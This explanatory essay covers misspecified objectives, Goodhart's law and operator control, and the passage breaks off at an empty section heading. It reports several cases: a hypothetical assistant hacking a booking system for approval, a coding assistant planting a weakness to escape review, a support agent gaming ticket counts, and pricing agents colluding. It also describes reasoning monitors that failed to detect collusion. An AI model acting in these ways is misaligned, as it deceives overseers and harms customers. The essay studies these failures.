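# Goal misspecification and loss of operator control in deployed optimisation systems

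## What are deployed optimisation systems, and who sets their objectives?

An optimisation system is software that chooses among options to raise or lower some measured quantity. Businesses use them to order the posts in a social feed, decide who gets a loan, set the price of a hotel room and, increasingly, answer customers' emails or buy supplies. The quantity might be minutes watched, loans repaid, profit or open support tickets, but in each case somebody picked it, or picked the data from which the software learned it. Problems start when improving that quantity no longer serves what the business cares about.

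The operator is the business that deploys a system and answers for it. The developer, often a different company, builds the system, and the users are the people who interact with it. A system's objective is the target that people set for it or train into it. This can be a loss function (a formula that gives higher numbers for worse performance), a reward (points for doing well), a business metric, or an instruction in plain English. The intended goal is what the operator wants, including everything nobody thought to write down. Intended goals are rarely measurable, so most objectives use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

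Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use a robot that has to move a mug to show how a designer's wishes, the written objective and the system's behaviour can differ. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken, and writes a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness and bad placement. The robot's behaviour may match neither the formula nor what the designer wanted. An operator can read the formula and watch the robot, but has no complete written statement of the designer's wishes to check them against.

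An objective is misspecified when the behaviour that scores best under it is not the behaviour the operator wants. A weak system may never find the best-scoring behaviour, so a poor metric can work well for a business for years and then fail when a software upgrade makes the system more capable.

Concern about misspecified objectives predates today's optimisation software. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener warned that when machines act too fast to interrupt, people must check beforehand that the goal they have built in is "the purpose which we really desire". *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), which updates a 1975 article, describes the same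 problem in managing people. An insurer judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the norm "When in doubt, pay it out!", because underpaid customers complained while overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, and writing to the physician for clarification would have slowed payment, which the firm also measured.

*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) defends such reward schemes, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once and can sensibly reward one while hoping for the other. That may well be right about people, who can pick up the unrewarded goal from colleagues and custom. Software can't pick it up unless somebody builds in a way to do so. It also lacks the motives that the usual remedies rely on, such as a claims clerk's fear of losing a bonus. In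 Emory University's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, the finance professor Wei Jiang points out that fiduciary duties and pay incentives presume an agent with interests that a principal can influence, deter or punish.

### Four kinds of system

A ranker puts items in order, such as the posts in a social feed. For each post, a model uses logs of past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to click and how long they will watch. A formula combines these estimates into a score, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. The objective depends on which behaviours engineers choose to predict and what weights somebody sets in the formula. Rudner and Toner give time on the site and the probability of a click as typical measures of engagement. Much of their appeal is that they can be taken from existing logs, though the logs don't record whether users were glad they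 spent the time.

A scorer gives each person or case a number, and a rule turns that number into a decision. For example, a patient who scores above some threshold gets an extra nurse's visit, or an applicant gets credit. The scorer's objective comes from the label, which is the past outcome the model learns to predict. A lender wants to know who could afford this loan, but its records show who repaid earlier loans, and they hold no outcomes for the people it turned away.

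Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which Rudner and Toner discuss, shows how much a system's behaviour depends on the label it is trained to predict. The tool rated résumés from one to five stars, and its developers trained it on the résumés of people Amazon had already hired. They wanted it to identify strong candidates, but it learned to identify candidates who resembled past hires. It gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and the engineers took several months to discover this. It is unclear how much recruiters relied on the tool.

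A pricing engine's objective is usually an explicit formula. If *c* is the cost of one unit and *D(p)* is the number of buyers the software predicts at price *p*, the engine chooses the price that maximises (*p* − *c*) × *D(p)*. Suppose a room costs a hotel 20 euros a night to service. At 60 euros the software predicts 50 bookings and a profit of 2,000 euros; at 80 euros, 40 bookings and 2,400 euros; at 100 euros, 28 bookings and 2,240 euros. It sets the price at 80 euros. The formula leaves out guests who feel cheated and never come back, so they don't affect the price unless someone adds a term for future bookings or caps the price.

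An agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. A purchasing assistant, told to keep the office in printer toner at the lowest price, might check the stock, compare suppliers, write to one of them for a discount and place the order. Its objective is given largely in sentences. A ranker can only reorder posts and a pricing engine can only change prices, because engineers fixed the list of possible outputs in advance. An agent puts together its own sequence of steps, so it has far more ways to get a good score, including some that nobody at the company has thought of. This difference probably matters more for control than the form of the objective.

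Genre and Parpais (2026), in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, carried out between February and April 2026. Of firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, most of them experimentally or to a limited extent. A quarter of those users had tools in a category that combines agents with coding tools, so at most about one firm in six used agents. Around a third of firms used predictive AI, the family that includes most rankers and scorers, as did 60% of those with 1,000 or more employees.

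Large companies are further along in adopting agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures deserve some caution, because McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI and respondents were describing their own employers. The shares are also lower for any single function. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the same survey, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 9% in service operations and 5% in supply chain or inventory management. Agents are thus established in the business software of many large firms, but they are still a minority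 practice in most departments.

### The three layers of an agent's objective

An agent's objective depends on the combination of the reward used in training, the operator's standing instructions and the user's request, which come from three different parties. It can't be found in a single line of code, as a pricing engine's can.

The developer supplies the training reward. Training begins with predicting the next word of a text, which Rudner and Toner describe as a powerful but imperfect proxy for giving sensible responses. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. The target is therefore a prediction of what raters will approve, based on what they can see. In the talk *Implications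 of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Google DeepMind safety researcher Dragan (2024) gives a hypothetical case in which a user asks an assistant for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces somebody else's name on a reservation with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, and training on that feedback makes the assistant more likely to do the same again.

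The operator also writes standing instructions that accompany every conversation (developers call these the system prompt) and decides which tools the agent may use. Typical instructions are "Be polite, refund up to 50 euros, pass legal threats to a person." A user might then ask for a refund of 80 euros. Developers generally train their models to put the operator's instructions above the user's, within limits that the developer sets. An operator who writes "never refund more than 50 euros" is therefore relying on the training to make the model follow that instruction, and has usually had no part in the training.

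Audiences often ask Dragan how a model could be clever enough to break into a booking system but fail to see that nobody wants that. Dragan answers that it probably would see it. Ten years ago, the worry was that a robot told to tidy a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards because it had no idea that people value such things. A current language model, if asked, would know that they do. But training made a high predicted rating the target, rather than doing what people would want, and a model can be able to describe what people would want while still acting to get a high rating.

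One possible way to close the gap is to ask the model what people want and train on its answers. Dragan thought this promising but unfinished. In 2024, Dragan showed a model that rejected a proposal when asked for "yes or no" with an explanation, but accepted it when asked for "yes or no" alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the difference between what a model can state and what its training rewarded does not depend on that demonstration.

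### One instruction, four different failures

A hypothetical company puts an agent on its support desk with the standing instruction "minimise open tickets". The company wants its customers' problems solved, and the number of open tickets is a decent proxy for that while human staff work the queue, since most people are reluctant to close a complaint they haven't dealt with. The agent starts sending each customer a link to the help pages and marking the ticket as resolved, and the number of open tickets falls to nearly zero. This is misspecification because the fault lies in the instruction, which the agent carried out.

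Closing unsolved tickets is also an example of reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Rudner and Toner cite a well-known research case in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a harbour collecting points, repeatedly setting its boat on fire, and never finished the race. Reward hacking is something a system does, whereas misspecification is a fault in the objective. Withdrawing the agent's permission to close tickets would stop that particular hack but wouldn't fix the instruction, so the agent might still lower the count by making the contact form harder to find.

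Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, in which a trained system pursues an unintended goal in new conditions even though its training objective was correct. Suppose the developer had rewarded the agent only when a human checker found the customer's problem solved, and had made clear throughout that "open" means "unsolved". In the training conversations, customers always wrote back if their problem was unsolved and stopped writing once it was solved, so an agent that pursued silence would have earned the same reward as one that pursued solutions. The company then adds a text-message line on which customers cannot reply. The agent, having learned to pursue silence, moves its hardest cases there, and the threads go silent although the problems remain unsolved.

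Real cases may be harder to classify, because a reward learned from human feedback can be slightly wrong from the start but appear correct until conditions change. Dragan describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose feedback in effect rewards code changes that go live, since reviewers miss subtle faults. Under review, the assistant produces useful code. If its operators give it wider permissions and stop checking each change, the highest-scoring action becomes planting a weakness that lets it release further changes without oversight.

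A bug can do harm even when the system's goal is right. The support agent might correctly close one solved ticket, and a fault in the ticketing software might then close every ticket from the same customer. An outsider can also misuse such a system. For example, a fraudster might pose as the IT department in a ticket and order the agent to close all complaints about a certain seller. Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm, through somebody's bad intentions or a failure unrelated to specification.

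These failures need different repairs, and the company can often tell from its own records which one it has. Under misspecification, the official metric looks excellent while customers are angry, so the company needs a different metric or instruction. Under misgeneralisation, the original measure still works, so human checkers who keep sampling tickets after launch will see worse results. The remedy is further training that covers the new conditions. A bug leaves a mismatch between the command the agent issued and what the database did. If an outsider tricked the agent, the log will contain a strange message just before the strange behaviour. A more capable model may be harder to trick, but under a bad instruction it may only find the shortcut sooner, and formal work on proxies explains precisely why.

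How much damage any of this does depends on operator control, which is the operator's practical ability to see what the system does, correct it, stop it and undo its effects. At the support desk, the manager exercises this control by reading a sample of closed tickets, rewording the instruction, switching the agent off and reopening tickets it closed. An operator can lack any one of these abilities and have the others. Wiener's factory owner could have stopped the machines on any day of those six months but did not know that he should. Wiener compared this condition to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he can no longer sense the position of his body. The support manager may have a complete log and a working off switch but be unable to undo the harm, because the customers left weeks ago.

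## Why does pushing a metric stop serving the goal behind it?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the best-known wording to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage does not explain why the measure fails or how badly. Several mechanisms can cause the failure, some much milder than others, and under some conditions an operator can optimise a proxy very hard and still get more of what it wants.

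### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a decision-maker who cannot act on a goal directly and so keeps only the options that score above a threshold on some metric. Raising the threshold pushes the metric harder. They describe four ways the relationship between metric and goal can then break down: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

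Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose an online shop tests many versions of its checkout page and keeps the one with the highest measured sales. Each page's score is its true value plus the luck of that week's test. Take both as deviations from an average of zero, and let value and luck be independent and vary by the same amount, following the same bell curve. One page scores 3. The two parts of the score behave identically, so on average each accounts for half of it:

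E[value | score = 3] = 3 × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise)) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

When the noise and the value have equal variance, a page scoring 3 has an expected value of 1.5, and a page scoring 2 has an expected value of 1. If the noise had three times the variance of the value, the page scoring 3 would have an expected value of only 0.75. A shop that budgets for 3 will be disappointed, but it was still right to choose that page over the one scoring 2. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact metric. A critic objects in the online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that the effect doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. That seems fair, since the metric here exaggerates the gain but still favours the page with the higher expected value.

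Extremal failure happens when optimisation moves a system out of the range in which people observed the metric working. A shop's records might cover customers who received between one and three promotional emails a week, and within that range more emails meant more sales. Software that fits a straight line to those records and maximises predicted sales will send twenty, and customers will block the sender. The model was too simple, but nothing in the records showed this. A model can also be correct within its range and fail outside it because different rules apply there. For example, a hotel's pricing engine may have learned demand correctly up to 100 euros a night, but above 120 euros many employers refuse to reimburse the room. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a software example in which the instruction "maximize test coverage" leads to tests that run every line of a program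 without checking its logic.

Causal failure occurs when a metric is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Suppose a subscription company's customers who complete their profiles stay longer, because keen customers do both. The company's software then repeatedly prompts everyone to complete the form, and the cancellation rate does not change. Profile completion still predicts retention among customers who do it unprompted, so the metric fails only when the company tries to raise it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in training language models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a model that learns to predict human ratings may base its scores partly on length, and selecting for those scores yields longer answers that are no better.

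Even an operator who understands the system perfectly can cause this kind of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of using a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. Building enough of them in one place slows the wind that the model described.

Adversarial failure involves another party with its own goals. If a marketplace ranks sellers by average rating, some sellers buy fake reviews. If it also pays a bonus for each new customer a seller brings in, some will invent customers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this response to a bounty a "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. The critic quoted above finds the adversarial category too broad to be very useful, and it is broad, since a hostile party can exploit any of the other three mechanisms. The category still matters for operators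 because the optimisation system itself might one day manipulate its metric deliberately, as the sellers do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left that possibility out of its experiments on the grounds that the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned against extrapolating its results to stronger ones.

### Limited resources and the attributes a proxy omits

An operator can't tell from any one of these mechanisms alone how bad things can get. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a result about this for one important case, where the objective leaves out some of the things the operator cares about.

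In their model, the world has *L* attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so some combinations of attribute levels are impossible, and raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The person gives the machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. This proxy is the machine's only connection to what the person wants. The machine raises the proxy score step by step, either reaching the best score available or increasing it indefinitely.

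Their first theorem says that if a machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its proxy is at its minimum. If one of them were any higher, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and improve its score, so the state would not be final. The argument depends on scarcity, because with unlimited resources the machine could raise the attributes in its proxy and would have no reason to change the others.

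For example, suppose a support desk has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, *s*, and quality, *q*. Its true value to the company is √*s* + √*q*, so each extra unit of effort on either adds less than the one before, but the metric records only √*s*.

| Effort on speed | Effort on quality | Metric (√*s*) | True value (√*s* + √*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
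| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The desk had been neglecting speed, so pushing the metric helps at first. By the time effort is evenly split, the metric has more than doubled and the true value has risen by 12%. A manager who checked customer satisfaction at that point would conclude that the metric works. Further pushing reduces the true value, slowly at first, and at 9 units of speed it is back at its starting level, while the metric is three times as high as it was. Moving the last unit of effort to speed adds 0.16 to the metric and removes 0.84 of true value. Early success is therefore weak evidence that a metric is safe to keep pushing.

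More resources don't solve the problem. If the company doubled the budget to 20 units and the software put all of it into speed, the true value would be 4.47, the same as when 10 units were split evenly.

The loss at this desk is limited because quality can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem about cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually takes utility below that level if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical way to meet this condition. At a real support desk, an agent could do worse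 than provide no quality at all, for instance by deleting a customer's account to close the ticket.

The theorem applies to any optimisation method, but it requires a proxy that stays fixed while the machine pursues it to the limit. Few businesses leave a metric unchanged for that long, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that frequent corrections can keep a sufficiently slow and efficient machine useful. The theorem also has no time scale, so an operator can't use it to predict how soon the harm will come.

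### Paying for one task among several

Economists studied the same problem in employees three decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why firms often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus on the task that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others. A firm that also values those other tasks may therefore do better with a weak bonus or none.

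The size of this effect depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains economists' distinction between substitutes and complements. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Speed and quality at the support desk compete for the same 10 units, so they behave as substitutes. If a better search tool let staff answer both faster and more accurately, rewarding speed might improve quality as well. An operator therefore needs to know how more attention to the measured part of a job affects the unmeasured parts, and can't learn this from a list of metrics.

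A fixed wage works because employees usually do a reasonable job without a bonus. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents, which have to get that habit from training. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and the goal its designers intended drives the rest. The agent gives an unmeasured quality only (1 − λ) times its intended weight, while a measured quality also gets weight from the evaluation. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities and that the result is worse than the best achievable.

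With every weight set to 1, the model predicts fairly mild losses at the support desk for moderate λ. At λ = 1/2, speed has twice the weight of quality and gets 8 of the 10 units, and the true value is 4.24, only 5% below the best possible. At λ = 2/3, the split is 9 to 1 and the value is 4.00, no better than the neglectful desk at the start. At λ = 0.9, the value drops to 3.46. Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. Their proof supports the claim that some distortion always remains, but a business may be able to tolerate a 5% loss.

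They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Every tool adds something to check, and so does every pair of tools that interact, because the output of one may be the wrong input for another. If all pairs interact, 5 tools give at least 15 things to check and 20 tools give at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share that the operator checks shrinks towards zero. The arithmetic is sound, but it gives every item equal weight. An operator that checks the ten interactions that could lose real money might cover a tiny share of the total and still catch most of the damage.

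### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

Some distortion seems hard to avoid, but whether any simplified objective is completely safe depends on which policies the system can choose from. A policy is a rule for what the system does in every situation, and it may involve chance, such as offering a discount to one randomly chosen customer in ten.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if one policy can score strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward, and unhackable otherwise. The paper proves that, on the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Any useful simplification of the true reward is therefore hackable on that set.

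Their example of a cleaning robot helps show why randomness matters. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must make a fixed choice of rooms, the proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one. It can do so once the robot is allowed to act randomly. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic, with a 10% chance each day, scores 0.1 on average and is worth 0.1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Whenever a proxy gives two policies the same score but one is worth more to the owner, adding a small chance of some rewarded action to the worse policy can make it score higher than the better one.

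Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that involve almost no randomness, because each group contains a continuous range of policies. If a system must instead choose from a finite list, such as ten price plans that a manager has approved, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant always exists, except in one degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified and excluded. This is only a modest comfort for an operator, because the company's own metric may not be such a proxy.

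*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this test "clearly too restrictive" because it rules out almost every proxy and can't distinguish reasonable proxies from ones unrelated to the goal. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. Their definition counts a proxy as hackable even if it misranks only policies that no training process would ever find, and they write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem is best read as showing that a vendor can't prove a simplified objective safe under every possible behaviour. The vendor might still show that it is safe under the behaviours its product can produce.

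### Can anyone find the breaking point?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from this work. It argues that misspecification is inevitable and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI should accept a principled limit on how far they optimise.

Their argument starts with training, which never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and the search for the best settings stops early. They then argue that the objective never fully matches what its developer wanted, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and often contradict one another. The objective is therefore only a proxy for the goal, and whether optimisation eventually does harm depends on how the two differ in extreme cases.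 Knowing that would require a mathematical description of the goal, which nobody can write.

The claim that misspecification is inevitable is convincing for a system meant to satisfy human preferences in general, but it depends on what "misspecification" means. Maier and colleagues use the term whenever the objective and the goal are different functions. The stricter sense depends only on the best-scoring behaviour, so it excludes many of these cases. For example, a delivery company's routing software may misjudge the cost of every bad route and still choose the best one. For narrow tasks like this, a difference between the objective and the goal may never matter.

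El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a metric depends on the tail of the error between the metric and the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

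Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the goal and the error both follow bell curves, very large errors are extremely rare, and the goal varies more than the error. As the threshold on the metric rises, the expected goal rises without limit. If the goal and the error are independent, at least half of any very high score comes from the goal, and this share approaches one half as the two variances become equal, as in the checkout example. But the correlation between metric and goal falls to zero among the top scorers. An analyst who looked only at the best-scoring options would find that they could no longer use the metric to tell them apart, and might wrongly conclude that selecting them had been pointless.

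Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which optimisation does harm, because very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low. Pushing the metric then mostly selects for error, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum. With one choice of settings, doubling an already high threshold cuts that expected value to about a quarter of what it was.

The risk to a business depends on whether its metric can be enormously wrong. In an average of thousands of honest customer ratings, the many small mistakes largely cancel out. But an agent that can write to the ticket database can set the count of open tickets to zero whether or not customers have been helped. Giving a system more access can therefore move a company from the benign case towards the harmful one without any change to the metric. Maier and colleagues regard the harmful case as a "plausible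 default" for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the metric ignores. Their worry is reasonable but still a conjecture, and they acknowledge that the underlying results hold only for specific families of distributions.

Moderate pressure on a metric can still help. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that judge a system by outcomes. They prove that a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe, in their technical sense, unless its objective carries an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good another is, or at best only about outcomes in the same cluster, which seems pessimistic. They also prove that however little information the designer supplies, some proxy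 under some limited amount of optimisation does better than acting without information, a result they call Goldilocks' law. They note that most reward hacking in earlier research was benign, and that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have found it.

Goldilocks' law doesn't specify how much optimisation is right, so it doesn't refute the claim about the breaking point. The peak in the support-desk example is easy to find, at 5 units of speed, but only because the example gives the true value. The metric's curve alone doesn't show where the peak is. A real company can't calculate the peak beforehand, but it can often tell when it has passed it by having people judge a sample of tickets each week and checking whether their verdicts have stopped improving. This works if the damage is visible and reversible. Maier and colleagues are chiefly concerned with systems that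 might resist correction before anyone notices, and a weekly sample would be little help against those. For a support desk or a pricing engine, their argument is a good reason to measure the goal separately, but a much weaker reason to stop optimising.

### The care-management score that predicted cost

The best-known real case of a proxy failing at scale involved software that many US health systems buy to score patients by risk. The failure required neither sophisticated software nor extreme optimisation. Health systems use the scores to allocate limited places in care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital.

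They compared the scores with the 2013 to 2015 medical records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the coming year.

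By that standard it worked well, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions at the 97th percentile, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This was because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because of unequal access to care, so cost depended on access as well as need. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that selecting equally sick patients would have raised the Black share of those flagged automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

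They then tested how much the label mattered by training three models on the same data, changing only the outcome to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of predicted risk when the label was total cost, and 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, such as that of emergency visits. Their share was 26.7%, nearly double the share under total cost, when the label was the number of active chronic conditions.

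This case also shows a limit of the mathematical results about benign proxies, which concern the average value of what a system selects. Cost is a decent guide to need on average, since very sick people tend to be expensive to treat, but the error in the hospital's score fell mainly on one group of patients. A metric can raise the average while systematically failing some of the people it ranks, and overall measures of accuracy may not reveal this.

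The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used existing records, so it doesn't establish whether the fairer ranking improved patients' care.

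In October 2019, two New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, asking the company to stop using the product unless it could show that the product did not discriminate. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule barring health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through decision-support tools. The rule also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs. A search for such inputs would have missed the hospital's score, because the fault was in the label the software was trained to predict.

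## What does software do when told only to maximise profit?

An instruction to maximise profit leaves out other things a company usually wants, such as staying within the law, keeping its word to suppliers and refunding customers who received a faulty product. Profit still looks like a safer objective than clicks or predicted medical costs, because it is close to what most businesses want. Economists first studied the consequences of such omissions in pricing software, and researchers have since watched language models run whole businesses, most of them simulated.

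### How pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning algorithms set prices for two competing firms. The firms make similar products at a cost of $1 a unit. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about $1.47, the competitive price. If they acted as a single company, they would charge about $1.93, the monopoly price. The algorithms were not given these figures and could not send each other messages. Each received only the previous round's prices and its own profit.

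The method is called Q-learning, and it amounts to filling in a table. There is a row for every pair of prices that the two firms might have charged in the last round, and a column for every price the algorithm could charge now. With 15 permitted prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, present and future, that follows from charging that price in that situation. After every round the algorithm updates the cell it has just used:

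new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns and δ sets how much future profit counts. The algorithm mostly tries prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

The term for future profit makes high prices possible. Suppose there are 100 potential customers in each round and each firm earns $33.75 when both charge the monopoly price. A firm that cuts its price to $1.66 takes customers from the other and earns $41.17, so an algorithm that counted only the current round would cut. But the cut also changes which row of its table each algorithm uses in the next round. If the rival's table rates a low price as the best response to a low price, a price war follows, and each firm earns $22.30 per round at the competitive price. A single round of price war costs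 the firm $11.45, more than the $7.42 it gained from the cut. After enough rounds like these, the algorithm's estimate for cutting falls below its estimate for holding, and it stops cutting. The rival's table changes in the same way, and both firms settle at a high price.

Calvano and colleagues took two trained pricing algorithms and forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in the next round, and over several more rounds both returned to roughly their original prices. Economists call this behaviour tacit collusion because the firms keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. The firms typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly, but most of that gain disappeared when future profit counted for little.

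Evidence from real markets is scarcer. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied German petrol stations, which have to report their price changes to a public database. Pricing software became widely available in Germany around 2017. No public record showed which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. Margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with local competitors, but did not rise at those without. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and stayed the same if only one did.

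Better demand forecasting can't easily explain this pattern, since it would also have helped a station without competitors. The rise also took about a year to appear, as expected if the algorithms had to learn. But the researchers inferred the adoption dates and could not inspect the software, so learned collusion is the most plausible explanation rather than an established one.

### Language models as price-setters

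Calvano's algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and they began by pricing at random, which few firms would tolerate. A language model starts with much more knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 play a similar pricing game, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and a place to keep notes between rounds. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on the prices.

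*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, examines the obvious remedy of telling the agents not to collude. Its main experiments use a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Two copies set prices against each other for 300 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for each instruction. The last column of the table below gives the average profit as a share of the gain from full collusion.

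| Instruction to both agents | Average price | Share of collusive gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| The same, plus Wikipedia's definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 1% |

Customers paid more under the prohibition, with or without the definition, and with it the average price exceeded even the monopoly price of $1.93. Profits fell too, because the agents had become worse at pricing. Judged by profits alone, the prohibition would seem to work, and to work better with the definition, so an operator checking such an instruction needs to look at prices as well.

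The same prompts steered OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 away from collusion more effectively, so the backfiring probably has more to do with small models than with prohibitions. This weakens the paper's recommendation that regulators should assume by default that reasoning agents will collude. Collusion is also especially likely between two copies of one model. Keppo and colleagues (2026) found that collusion weakens when competing agents differ as much as they typically would in real markets.

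The researchers also found that reading an agent's written reasoning can fail to reveal collusion. They altered the small model's internal activations to make its pricing more or less collusive. Its share of the collusive gain moved from 1% to 78%, but another model that read the written reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. Seven different judge models did no better. The intervention was artificial, and agents left to themselves often write openly about their cartels, but the result supports the paper's proposal to certify pricing agents by the prices and profits they produce in tests. Most large economies punish explicit price-fixing but largely permit tacit collusion, so written evidence of an agreement matters a great deal in court.

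### A simulated year of trading

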